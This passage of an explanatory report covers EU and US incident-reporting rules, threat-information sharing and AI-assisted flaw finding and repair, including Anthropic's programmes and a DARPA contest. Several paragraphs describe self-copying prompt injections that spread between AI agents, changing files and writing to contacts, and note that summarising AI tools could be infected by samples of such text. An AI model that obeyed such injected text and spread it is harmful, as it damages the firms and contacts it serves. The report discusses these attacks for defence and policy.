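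Two of DORA's technical requirements are well suited to containing an outbreak. Financial firms must design their network connections so that they can sever them instantly to prevent contagion, and when they restore backups using their own systems, they must use systems separate from the original ones. Neither provision mentions AI. A bank could satisfy both and still restore infected notes if it hadn't determined when the infection began.

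Many companies in the invoice and freight scenarios fall outside these rules. In the EU, the food manufacturer would probably come under NIS2 unless it was small, but the packaging company probably wouldn't. The directive's list of transport businesses includes ports and shipping companies but not ordinary hauliers or freight brokers. Details vary between countries because each government applies NIS2 through its own law.

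In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) could eventually require more organisations to report attacks. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The final rule was still awaiting White House approval on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 and to exempt many small businesses. A small haulier that is exempt could still pass an infection to hundreds of customers.

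### Sharing warnings

Each company sees only part of an outbreak, as the brokers and hauliers did in the earlier example, so companies need to exchange information. CISA's new reporting form uses standard terms for attack methods so that the agency can connect related cases. CISA has also set up a body called ANCHOR-CI to share information with industry, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September*. In the EU, DORA allows financial firms to exchange information about threats within trusted groups.

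A warning about an agent infection should describe how it spreads, because the wording of the injected text may change. Useful details include the kind of message that arrived, the files the agent changed, the framework it used and the contacts it wrote to. Companies may also need to share samples of the text, but in a form that AI systems won't read automatically. Many security teams now use AI to summarise reports, so an email containing the text could infect their own systems.

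### Finding and repairing flaws with AI

AI can help defenders find software flaws before attackers use them. *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to a powerful model, and that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2026. That figure comes from Anthropic and counts flaws found, not repaired. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

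On 8 October Anthropic launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies AI models, engineers and threat research to firms that protect industrial systems. Its 11 founding partners include CrowdStrike, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) explains that operators often can't take such systems offline to install a patch, so known flaws may remain for years. Using a model to find more flaws doesn't solve this. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) says it is unclear how partners will test repairs without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing. Anthropic itself says critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

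Anthropic also began offering free scans of open-source software. Its scanner sends reports to the software's maintainers without human review, so some may be wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that some projects had asked for all the findings, even unreviewed ones. Skipping review gets warnings to maintainers sooner, but if a project's coding agent applied the suggested repairs automatically, a mistaken report could introduce a fault into software that thousands of companies install.

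There is some independent evidence that AI can repair flaws as well as find them. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. The contest did not test whether a power station or port could install the repairs safely, or how well the newer models in Anthropic's programme work.

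Faster patching would help most against worms like the Toronto one, which break in through ordinary software flaws, and much less against self-copying prompts, which don't need such flaws.
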